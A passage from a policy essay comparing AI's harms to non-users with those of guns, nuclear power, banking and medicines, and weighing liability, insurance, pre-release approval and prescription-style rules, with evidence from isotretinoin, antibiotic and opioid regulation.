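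| Nuclear power | High in a major accident | Neighbours little | Accident | Yes | Fallout crosses borders | Thousands of deaths, lost land | Yes |
| Aviation | 7% in one crash, 92% in one attack | Passengers yes, people below none | Accident, rarely attack | Yes | No | Thousands, in an attack | Yes |
| Banking | No agreed figure | Customers partly, others none | Mostly none | Partly | Yes, between firms | Global recession | No |
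| AI: fraud and deepfakes | Nearly all victims | None | Deliberate | Often not | Images spread as copies | Very many separate victims | No |
| AI: cyberattack | Nearly all victims | None | Deliberate | Often not | Yes, through networks | Failure of essential services | Mostly no |
| AI: biological misuse | Nearly all victims | None | Deliberate | Uncertain | Yes, between people | Pandemic | Model no, laboratory materials yes |
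| AI: driverless cars | Not known for deaths | Passengers yes, pedestrians hardly | Accident | Yes, from vehicle logs | One fault can affect a fleet | Many crashes at once | Yes |

Fraud and deepfakes most resemble gun homicide. The user means to hurt an outsider, usually one at a time, and looks much like any other customer at the point of sale. But a swindler, unlike a shooter, can be on a different continent from the victim. A gun shop also can't control a gun after selling it, whereas an AI company can still cut off a user's access, unless it has released an open-weight model, which anyone can copy.

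Cyberattacks most closely resemble bank failures, although banks usually fail without anyone intending it. Trouble at one bank spreads to others through loans and payments, and an intrusion at one software supplier can spread to all the organisations that depend on it. The two risks also overlap. Davies and Smakman note that in 2023 the Bank of England listed cyberattacks among the main risks to Britain's financial system.

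Biological misuse is harder to compare with existing products. A pathogen released this way would spread from person to person, as resistant bacteria do, but antibiotic resistance builds up over decades as a side effect of treating the sick. Civil nuclear power is probably the better comparison, because in both cases nearly all the expected harm comes from a rare and very large event. Governments also guard nuclear material against theft, and the equivalent for biology is to guard the DNA, equipment and samples that an attacker would still need after getting advice from a model. The comparison fails on quantity, because a virus can reproduce, unlike a reactor or the scarce uranium that fuels it.

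Driverless cars resemble ordinary cars, differing mainly in that they have no driver to license. The company that writes the software now makes most of the decisions that a driving test is meant to improve. A mistake in that software can affect thousands of cars, instead of the one car that a bad driver controls.

A general-purpose model does not belong in any single row, because the same system may help with a phishing email, a genetics question and a company's accounts. The share of its harm that falls on third parties will depend on what people ask it to do, just as the share for guns differs between Washington and Wyoming. Controls suited to one row may be useless in another. Guarding laboratory materials does not protect a woman depicted in a deepfake, and requiring chatbot users to pass the equivalent of a driving test would not stop a competent fraudster. It makes more sense to choose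 a comparison for each use, although the developer still has to decide on one set of safeguards for the underlying model.

### Lessons drawn from medicines and finance

Two research institutes have studied these comparisons in detail, and both found that they work only in part. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and former officials, examines what AI regulation could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has to approve a medicine before a company can market it. Its powers grew after disasters. In the 1930s a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide poisoned more than a hundred people, and a 1938 law then made companies prove that a drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects, which led to a 1962 law that made companies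 also prove that a drug worked.

The AI Now Institute concludes from this that requiring approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the company when it has most reason to cooperate. The requirement also forces companies to produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist, since people understood little about how drugs worked until a regulator demanded evidence. The institute adds that regulators should ask about benefits, which AI policy has tended to neglect, as well as risks.

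These lessons are mainly about users. A medicine's benefits and risks usually fall on the same patient, so the FDA can sensibly weigh one against the other. A voice-cloning tool benefits its user, while the risk of fraud falls on the people who receive the calls. Proof that the tool works would not reassure them, because a more convincing clone makes fraud easier. The AI Now Institute partly recognises this problem. It distinguishes the "users" who buy an AI system from the people they use it on, who often have less power and cannot opt out, and it wants regulators to count benefits to society as a whole. But its examples are mostly people whom an organisation knowingly assesses, such as job applicants and patients. Someone whose records are stolen by a hacker has no such relationship with anyone who bought the AI.

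The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval fits finished applications better than general-purpose models. A drug company claims that its product treats a certain disease, and a trial can test that claim. The developer of a general-purpose model makes few claims that specific, and nobody can list all the model's uses in advance. The model also keeps changing, unlike a drug. For these models, the institute suggests looking at emissions monitoring or at how financial regulators treat risks to the whole financial system.

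Davies and Smakman compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, using case studies and expert interviews. They accept that AI has no perfect analogy. The financial protections they describe fall into two kinds, and only one does much for outsiders.

The first kind protects customers. British financial firms have a "Consumer Duty" to put customers' needs first, and consumers can take complaints to a free ombudsman. Davies and Smakman suggest a similar ombudsman for AI. It could help third parties, but only if it heard complaints from people who had never dealt with the AI company. These people would also have to know that AI was involved, and the British scheme for reporting drug reactions is not encouraging, because it misses most reactions even though patients know what they took.

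In its stress tests, the Bank of England imagines several serious shocks at once and works out whether each of the largest banks would survive them. It can make the weak ones hold more capital. This protects people who have no account with a weak bank but would lose their jobs if it brought others down. A similar test for AI might suppose that a widely used model failed, or began to give subtly wrong answers, in hundreds of hospitals on the same day. This test would be harder to run, because regulators can measure fairly well how much loss a bank can absorb but have no comparable measure of how well a hospital can cope without its AI.

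Of the three regimes, the carbon rules are the most concerned with harm to third parties, since almost nobody harmed by a power station's emissions is its customer. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to limit national emissions for each five-year period and report on progress. Davies and Smakman see a similarity with some collective effects of AI, such as the spread of unreliable information. But the government can set a limit only because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and there is no such unit for misinformation. The Act also binds the government, not companies, and has no penalty for missing a target, though citizens can go to court.

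### Why AI cannot yet be ranked

AI's harm to people who do not use it is hard to compare with that of cars or tobacco. A ranking by deaths would put AI near the bottom today, mostly because the AI harms counted so far are stolen money and sexual images. There is no agreed way to convert such images into an equivalent number of deaths.

Comparisons can be unfair even when both harms are measured in the same unit. Davies and Smakman cite a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said they had been victims of AI-made nude images, and compare this with a British rate of 1.3% for violent crime. But the survey figure appears to include anyone who had ever been a victim, while the crime rate covers only one year in Britain, and far more than 1.3% of people suffer violence over a lifetime.

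Comparing these harms also requires estimating what would have happened without AI. Researchers on antibiotic resistance separate deaths "attributable" to resistance, which would not have happened without it, from the larger number "associated" with it. Their 2050 forecast for associated deaths is more than four times the one for attributable deaths. AI has no attributable figure. The FBI's total for AI-related fraud is closer to an associated figure, because it counts losses in cases where AI came up. If the gap for fraud were as wide as the gap for resistance, AI would be responsible for less than a quarter of those losses.

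Rare disasters also make these harms hard to compare, because past deaths are a poor guide to future ones. In 1985, a count of the people killed by civil nuclear power outside its plants would have been almost zero, but the Chernobyl disaster happened the next year. The count for AI-aided biological attacks is zero, which is consistent with either a negligible risk or a serious one.

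## Why do markets and courts leave part of the cost with the victims?

An AI developer has to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster before anyone knows whether it will happen. If most of the harm would fall on people who don't use its AI, customers give the developer little reason to spend. Courts can change this by making the developer pay damages. But the developer may not have enough money to pay them, the victims may not know whom to sue, or the law may not give them a claim.

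### A safeguard worth buying

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders, and that a $300 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth its price because it would reduce expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy it, since its own expected bill would fall by $500 million. If the developer faced no liability, it would gain nothing from buying the safeguard, except perhaps less damage to its reputation.

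If the developer could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected damages would be $100 million without the safeguard and $50 million with it, so it would be spending $300 million to save $50 million. Economists call a firm that cannot pay the full damages it might owe "judgment-proof". The safeguard would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $60 billion to lose. Even a firm that could pay the whole $100 billion would leave the safeguard out if it expected victims to recover only half of their losses, because the safeguard would then save it only $250 million.

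This example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court that weighed the costs correctly would find it careless to leave out this safeguard, so a firm that bought it would owe nothing. The firm with $10 billion would then save $100 million by buying the safeguard, which is still less than it costs. But a firm with $30 billion to $60 billion would buy the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability.

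Ramakrishnan (2026) makes the same point with larger sums in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer with less than $1 trillion can choose between a model release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it was careful.

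The largest technology companies are far from this limit. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would be very unlikely to bankrupt any of them. Only an enormous disaster would bring these companies to the limit, but smaller developers would reach it much sooner.

### Liability or rules in advance

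In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between awarding damages after an accident and setting safety rules beforehand. He thought two of them generally favour liability. One is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which makes sense if the firm understands the danger and the cost of avoiding it better than a regulator does. The other is administrative cost, since courts have to act only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful firms as well as careless ones.

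The other two, the firm's ability to pay and its chance of escaping a suit, favour regulation. A safety rule can bind a firm that could not pay for the harm, and it does not depend on a victim finding out who was responsible. Shavell concluded that societies should normally use both methods.

For AI, the balance depends on the harm. If a well-known commercial service generates a sexual deepfake and posts it publicly, the victim can see where it came from and the company can probably pay. Liability could work in that case, although one victim's damages may not cover a lawyer's fees. A person who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn which company's software made it. A pandemic could cause more harm than any company could pay for. A developer also knows its own model better than a regulator does, but a bank may know more about how scammers use voice clones, and a virologist may know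 more about which answers would help an attacker.

### A model of testing and approval

Sometimes nobody knows how dangerous a new system is, and the developer is more optimistic than everyone else. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this situation with a single developer who has designed an algorithm and can sell it to some or all of *N* households over two periods. Each user gets a benefit *u*, net of any harm to that user. Each sale also imposes an uncertain harm *e* on every household and on the developer.

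A sale is worthwhile for society if its benefit, *u*, is at least the total harm, (*N* + 1)*e*, where *e* is the harm to the developer and to each of *N* households. The developer captures the whole benefit through the price but bears only its own share of the harm, so it will sell whenever *u* is at least *e*. With 999 households and a benefit of $100, a sale is worthwhile only if it costs each person 10 cents or less, but the developer would sell even if it cost each person $99.

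A developer can learn how harmful an algorithm is by first releasing it to a limited group. But the test can hurt outsiders, so an unregulated developer tests on too many people, or skips the test and releases the algorithm to everyone.

One remedy is full liability, which charges the developer for all the harm after it happens. In the model, this works perfectly if the developer and the public expect the same harm. It fails if the developer is more optimistic, because the developer then expects to pay too little. A developer who is certain that the algorithm is harmless will always release it. Limited liability, which the model represents by capping each period's payment at that period's sales revenue, is even less effective. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But the right tax also depends on what the developer believes, and developers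 would have reason to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage policy reaches the best outcome. The regulator first either allows full release or sets a maximum size for a test. Once the results are in, it approves the algorithm or orders its withdrawal. The policy works even with limited liability because it does not rely on the developer's fear of paying damages. The May 2026 version of the paper reaches the same conclusion.

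An earlier version, from 2023, instead recommended mandatory testing combined with liability. When tests were cheap, this combination came close to the best outcome without requiring approval, even with limited liability. Approval alone fell short, and so did liability alone if developers could go bankrupt.

The two versions' results differ largely because the developer has different choices in each. In the earlier version, the developer also decides how novel to make the algorithm, and can aim for something too risky if the regulator judges only the finished product. In the later version, the algorithm already exists. Real developers choose what to build, so the later version probably makes approval look better than it is. The earlier version probably does the same for liability, because it assumes that everyone agrees about the risk and that a test on a few people fully reveals the harm.

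Both versions assume a regulator that acts in the public interest and can measure harm to outsiders. Harm from misuse will be hard to measure, because a criminal may wait until the test is over. The test also limits how many people may use the algorithm, without restricting who they are.

### Do developers owe a duty to people their users hurt?

In the nineteenth century, people injured by a product could usually sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case, broke with that rule. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that even a pedestrian hit by a defective car could then sue its manufacturer. A person who has never dealt with an AI company can therefore sue it, but still has to show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury.

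Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only part of American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that clearly applies to AI developers. Negligence law covers foreseeable physical injuries, but it covers financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. This is a serious gap because victims of fraud mostly lose money and victims of deepfakes mostly suffer emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release AI agents that commit acts that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. This would help people defrauded by an AI agent acting on its own more than people defrauded by someone using AI.

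The suits over the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings concern physical injuries, but human attackers inflicted them. OpenAI could still be liable, because a company can be liable for a crime that it should have foreseen and guarded against. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's account and that its staff discussed calling the police. OpenAI says its reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. The attack came about eight months later. In the Florida case, if ChatGPT gave the advice that the state's attorney general alleges, the conversation as a whole may have suggested an attack, although each question could have an innocent explanation.

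The Tumbler Ridge suits also depend on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. American law does not generally require people to report someone who seems dangerous. Courts have made exceptions for certain relationships, such as that between a therapist and a patient, and the plaintiffs need a similar exception for a chatbot company. They can argue that calling the police takes little effort and that OpenAI knew things the police did not. But a broad duty might lead companies to report large numbers of harmless people. If one flagged user in 10,000 was going to attack somebody, reporting every flagged user would give the police 9,999 false alarms for each real one. The California court may also have to decide whether Canadian law applies. The Florida claims depend less on a duty to warn, because they can rest on what ChatGPT itself told the accused.

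Under product liability law, victims could argue that ChatGPT's design is defective if it helps to plan a shooting and a safer design was available. OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT is a service or a source of information, not a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product. Sharkey thinks courts should treat AI as a product because it can do harm on such a large scale. Sharkey also cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could have a duty to warn about asbestos in parts that others later added to its equipment. By analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to act if it learned that users were adapting the generator to produce sexual images of children. The analogy is weaker for the shootings, because the equipment in *DeVries* needed the added parts to work, whereas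 ChatGPT works without being used to plan crimes.

Free speech is another possible defence. American courts have usually refused to make publishers pay for what readers do with a book. One exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. The widow of a man killed at Florida State argues that free speech does not protect the company, according to Law360. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide go ahead, and declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point.

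OpenAI has asked a US court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether the company owed a duty to the victims of either shooting.

### Who can claim under the EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. Individuals harmed by a defective product can claim compensation even if they did not buy or use it. A cyclist hit by a driverless car with faulty software could therefore sue the carmaker, but a company that lost money because of the fault could not sue under the directive.

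The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property only for work. It covers lost or corrupted data only if the victim did not use the data for work at all. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a pensioner tricked by a cloned voice into sending money has no claim under the directive. A woman shown in a deepfake has a claim only if she suffers a medically recognised psychological injury, because a breach of privacy alone is not enough.

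The victim also has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider reasonably foreseeable uses, which can include misuse. If the product was defective, its maker cannot reduce the damages just because somebody else's act contributed to the harm. But an image generator is not defective merely because someone abused it, and courts will have to decide how much resistance to abuse the public is entitled to expect. The directive helps victims with proof by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect in some cases that are too technical for the victim to prove. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so victims may have no claim against the developers of some open-weight models.

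The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 (Bird & Bird, *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*). De Boiscuille (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, considers the product directive broader than the old rules but still limited in its ability to compensate victims, which seems right for the outsiders in the FBI's fraud figures.

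### Insurance

A government could deal with judgment-proof developers by requiring them to insure. In the earlier example, full cover for the $100 billion harm would cost at least $1 billion without the safeguard and $500 million with it, so the saving would more than pay for the safeguard. But Trout puts the commercial limit on cover for one company at about $20 billion, and at that level the safeguard would cut the premium by only about $100 million.

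Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this "moral hazard". Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if both firms would otherwise take too little care and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. American Nuclear Insurers is one of the better examples of an insurer that works to prevent losses. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

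Insurers have the most reason to work on preventing harm when they cover a few large customers against very large losses, and when they specialise in one industry. A sole insurer, or one owned by its policyholders, can also keep more of the benefit of its safety research, which competitors might otherwise copy. Clear and strict liability rules also encourage prevention, because when liability is open to dispute, an insurer may find it cheaper to weaken the victims' case than to prevent the harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who hid damaging information about their customers' security.

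Trout recommends that governments require the major AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance, preferably from a specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject, but the article also describes many cases in which insurance failed to reduce harm. The proposal is aimed at accidents. People cannot insure against the consequences of crimes they plan to commit. A developer might be able to insure against lawsuits for failing to stop such crimes, but the insurer would have to predict the behaviour of criminals who change their methods.

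Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, largely because the policies do not mention AI. But insurers have begun to write exclusions for it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Even without an AI exclusion, many policies would not cover some of the worst outcomes, because they already exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

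An insurance exclusion could make a business more careful, because its own money is at risk. But if the business has little money, a victim may win in court and still collect almost nothing.

### Does liability make developers look for risks?

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for relying heavily on liability. As Ramakrishnan reports, Weil thinks negligence is too weak for the most advanced AI, because courts ask whether a developer left out a particular precaution. If nobody knows how to predict or prevent a dangerous behaviour, victims cannot point to a missing precaution, and they would also struggle to prove that more testing would have prevented their injury. Strict liability avoids both problems by making the developer pay whether or not it was careless.

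Weil also proposes a way to deal with bankruptcy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters too large to compensate. Suppose that the model in the earlier example also has a 20% chance of causing a minor incident of this kind, and that the safeguard would halve that chance too. If a court would award $4.5 billion in punitive damages for the incident, the safeguard saves the firm $450 million on top of the original $50 million, so the firm with $10 billion now buys it. This works only if minor incidents come before large disasters, and if courts can recognise them as warnings and estimate the harm that might have followed.

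Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. Courts can find that releasing a product was itself negligent, as Pennsylvania's highest court did when it held that a drug company could be liable for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take. Courts also often relax the rules of proof when victims have no other realistic way to show what caused an injury. Strict liability could also discourage developers from releasing models that greatly benefit people who do not pay for them, such as everyone protected by better defensive software.

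Ramakrishnan's more serious worry is that, under both kinds of liability, a developer that tests its model for dangers creates evidence that victims can use against it. If it finds a risk and releases the model anyway, that evidence may persuade a jury to add punitive damages. A company that cared only about money might therefore prefer not to test. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, for example, the plaintiffs' best evidence of foreseeability exists because OpenAI scanned conversations and had people review them. If courts made companies liable only for dangers they knew about, a company could lower its legal risk by scanning less. A duty of reasonable monitoring would reduce that incentive.

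Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation also gives developers a reason to choose open release, even when it makes misuse more likely. If criminals use a model through the developer's servers, the developer's logs may record what it did for them. But if they download an open-weight model, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminals used. Negligence law offsets this incentive a little, because a jury may decide that the release itself was careless.

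Sharkey argues nearly the opposite, that liability reveals information. Her main example is medicines. The FDA cannot closely watch all 11,000 drugs on the market, and lawsuits have uncovered dangers that it missed. The threat of a suit also gives manufacturers a reason to keep monitoring a drug after they start selling it.

Both effects are probably real. But a drug company has to run trials before it can sell a drug, so it cannot avoid legal risk by staying ignorant, and lawsuits then add to what the FDA already knows. American AI developers face no comparable requirement, so Ramakrishnan's worry applies more strongly to AI than to medicines. Sharkey wants review before release as well as lawsuits afterwards, so the two scholars' recommendations differ less than their arguments do.

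Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for harm or to hire independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, and wants a law that requires developers to investigate risks and gives independent experts or officials the power to check their work. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but by 2026 he thought they were emerging.

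## Do prescription rules protect anyone besides the patient?

Unlike a lawsuit, a prescription rule applies before anyone is hurt. Governments introduced these rules mainly to protect patients from their own medicines. But some of these drugs can also hurt other people, and in a few cases there is enough evidence to judge whether a rule made those people safer.

### How a drug becomes prescription-only

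In the early twentieth century, Americans could buy most medicines without seeing a doctor. A 1938 law required drug labels to give adequate directions for use. Within two months, according to FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's history, officials had begun to identify drugs that no label could make safe for patients to take on their own, including the sulfa drugs, an early treatment for bacterial infections. In practice, manufacturers still decided which of their products needed a doctor's supervision, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Carl Durham, Champion of Pharmaceutical Reform* (2016).

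The Durham–Humphrey Amendment of 1951 replaced manufacturers' discretion with a legal test. A drug is prescription-only if its toxicity, other potential for harm or the way people have to use it makes it unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision. The test doesn't specify whom the drug has to be safe for, but the natural reading is the person taking it.

Several parties make separate checks on prescription drugs. The FDA decides whether a drug needs a prescription and what its label says. The prescriber diagnoses the patient and judges whether the drug's likely benefit to that patient outweighs its risks. The pharmacist checks that the prescription is genuine, that the dose makes sense and that the drug will not react badly with the patient's other medicines. State boards license prescribers and pharmacists and can revoke their licences. The FDA doesn't review individual prescriptions,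 and a doctor may lawfully prescribe a drug for a purpose the agency never approved.

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 adds restrictions on drugs that people might abuse, which it sorts into five schedules. Drugs in Schedule I have no accepted medical use. Schedule II includes strong opioids such as oxycodone, and patients need a new prescription for every supply. Patients can refill a prescription for a Schedule III or IV drug up to five times in six months. Prescribers of controlled drugs also have to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug with a particularly serious risk. A REMS can make a patient's supply depend on a test result or on registration in a database.

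Most of these checks concern the patient, and the prescriber's main professional duty is also to the patient. This is a problem when the patient wants something that hurts others. For example, someone with a bad cold may want an antibiotic just in case. Any benefit would go to that patient, but the antibiotic helps breed resistant bacteria that may infect a stranger years later. A doctor who refuses gains nothing from protecting the stranger and may lose the patient to another doctor.

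### Isotretinoin and thalidomide

Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, can cause severe birth defects if a woman takes it while pregnant. A fetus is a borderline third party. This should be one of the easier cases for a prescription rule, because the patient normally wants to avoid the harm as much as the regulator does.

The US programme, iPLEDGE, replaced a less strict one called SMART in 2006. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes how it worked. Wholesalers, pharmacies, prescribers and all patients, including men, had to register in one database. A woman who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting treatment and another every month. She also had to choose two forms of contraception. Each month she and her doctor entered her choices separately, and the entries had to match before she could get her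 next supply. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* adds that a woman could instead commit to complete abstinence.

Even so, the programme received reports of more than 4,600 pregnancies between 2006 and 2017. The annual rate peaked at 0.65% in the first year, perhaps partly because monthly testing found pregnancies that had previously gone unreported, and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%.

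Reviews disagree about whether iPLEDGE improved on SMART. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme* reports no significant reduction in fetal exposure. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* says that the risk fell significantly in a study of 9,912 courses of treatment at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health-care organisation. But that study found only 29 exposed pregnancies across both programmes, too few to distinguish a modest improvement from chance.

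A comparison with Canada, where the programme is voluntary, also suggests that the extra steps added little. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* gives rates of 3.3 to 6.5 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in the US between 1997 and 2017, and 3.1 to 6.2 in Canada between 1996 and 2011. The comparison isn't exact, since the US period includes nine years before iPLEDGE and the US figure relies on reports that doctors and patients chose to submit, which probably miss some pregnancies. The Canadian figure comes from the health records of 59,271 women, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*.

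Warnings and ordinary medical caution may already prevent most exposures to isotretinoin during pregnancy. American women aged 15 to 44 had about 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 in 2011, or about 19 over the five months of a typical course of the drug. Women taking it have far fewer, although some are young teenagers who would be unlikely to get pregnant anyway. The remaining exposures depend on whether people use contraception correctly, which a database can't show.

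In February 2026 the FDA approved changes to iPLEDGE to reduce the burden on patients, doctors and pharmacies (*iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*). The changes took effect on 15 November, according to a notice from NCPA, an association of community pharmacists (*Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15*, 2026). Tests before treatment must still be done in a medical setting, but later ones may be done at home. The FDA tells prescribers who rely on home tests to guard against patients falsifying the results (*Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS*).

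Thalidomide has a similar programme and appears to have a better record. The US approved the drug in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and doctors now use it mostly for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Its programme has recorded very few exposed pregnancies. But people with myeloma are typically in their sixties or older, so few of them could become pregnant whatever the rules. In 2007, doctors in Brazil, where leprosy is more common, described three new cases of children with thalidomide injuries.

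The FDA is loosening this programme too, along with those for two related drugs. The changes allow home pregnancy tests in some cases and drop certain patient surveys, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026).

### Antibiotics in Mexico and Brazil

Antibiotics are a harder case, because the people at risk are strangers to both the doctor and the patient. Mexico and Brazil had long required prescriptions for them, but private pharmacies commonly ignored the law. *Country data on AMR in Brazil* cites an estimate that 46% of antibiotic sales there were made without a prescription. Both countries began enforcing the rule in 2010. Mexican pharmacies had to keep and register prescriptions or face fines, and Brazilian ones had to keep copies.

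In *Impact of Over-the-Counter Restrictions on Antibiotic Consumption in Brazil and Mexico*, Santa-Ana-Tellez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2013) used private-sector sales data from 2007 to mid-2012 to test whether the level or trend of antibiotic sales changed after the restrictions were enforced. To allow for changes in the economy or the health system, they compared antibiotics with blood-pressure medicines, which the restrictions did not affect.

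Sales fell immediately in both countries, by 1.35 standard daily doses per 1,000 people per day in Brazil and 1.17 in Mexico, or roughly 17% and 12% of winter sales before enforcement. The trend did not change significantly in either country. In Brazil, sales kept growing from the lower level and by 2012 were about 49% higher than in 2007. In Mexico, sales were already falling before enforcement, and *Country data on AMR in Mexico* notes that some researchers attribute the long decline to people having less money for medicines.

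If enforcement had ended every sale without a prescription in Brazil and changed nothing else, sales would have fallen by nearly half. The drop was much smaller, probably because many customers got a prescription and many pharmacies went on selling without one. In Mexico, pharmacies opened doctors' offices next door or on the premises and sent customers there for a prescription, as market consultants had recommended to avoid losing antibiotic sales. In Brazil, there were anecdotal reports that nobody was properly checking whether pharmacies kept the prescription copies.

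Other studies broadly agree about the immediate drop. *Assessing the impact of law enforcement to reduce over-the-counter (OTC) sales*, a systematic review, found five Brazilian studies, all of which reported lower total sales, though they differed on the later trend. One of them, by Moura and colleagues, found a larger immediate fall of 1.87 doses, with the biggest declines in richer regions and state capitals, according to *Strategies to Improve Antimicrobial Utilization with a Special Focus on Developing Countries*. Consumption fell much more in Chile after 1999, by 5.56 doses. Chile had also run an educational campaign and involved its pharmacists, but it did not keep these efforts up, and consumption rose again from 2002.

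There is some evidence that the drop in sales came from people who didn't need antibiotics. The gap between winter and summer sales narrowed, especially in Mexico, as you would expect if fewer people were taking antibiotics for colds and flu. But these studies measured sales, not resistant infections, so they can't show how many people other than the patients the policy protected.

Requiring a prescription also doesn't ensure that the drug is needed. In 2016, Fleming-Dutra and colleagues compared a national sample of US medical visits in 2010 and 2011 with treatment guidelines. They estimated that 30% of antibiotic prescriptions written outside hospitals were unnecessary, as were about half of those for coughs, sore throats and similar complaints. A doctor often can't tell a bacterial infection from a viral one in a short appointment, and writing a prescription is the easier way to end the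 visit.

### Opioids in the triplicate states

When Purdue Pharma launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996, five US states had stricter rules than most for prescribing Schedule II drugs. California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to use a state-issued form in triplicate. The doctor kept one copy and the patient took the other two to the pharmacy, which sent one to a state agency. The agency could look for doctors who prescribed suspiciously large amounts.

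Purdue's research found that doctors in these states disliked the extra work and feared that the government would question their judgment. It recommended promoting the drug only in the other states. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) draws on this research, obtained from unsealed court documents, and uses the difference between the states as a natural experiment.

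By 2000, states that did not require triplicate prescription forms were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as states that did. Overdose death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1996, but then rose much faster in the states without the requirement. Alpert and colleagues estimate that those states would have had 34% fewer drug overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had required the forms when OxyContin launched.

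The triplicate rule seems to have protected people largely by making their state a poor market for Purdue. All five states abandoned the form by 2004, yet their overdose rates stayed relatively low, so the form itself may not have been the lasting cause. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their triplicate forms in 1994, two years before the launch, and their overdose deaths then rose about as fast as in states that had never had one. Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing made the difference. Purdue directed its sales visits to doctors who already prescribed a lot of opioids, so a state that started with few such doctors continued to get fewer visits.

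There were only five triplicate states, and four of them are among the largest in the country, so something else about them could explain part of the result. Alpert and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared only large states or only urban counties. They also found almost no difference in the supply of hydrocodone, an opioid that did not require the form for most of the period, which makes a general difference in attitudes to painkillers a less likely explanation. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, a published critique, still argues that the evidence is largely uninformative about OxyContin's role. It attributes some of the deaths to the drug, but only as part of a broad increase in prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012.

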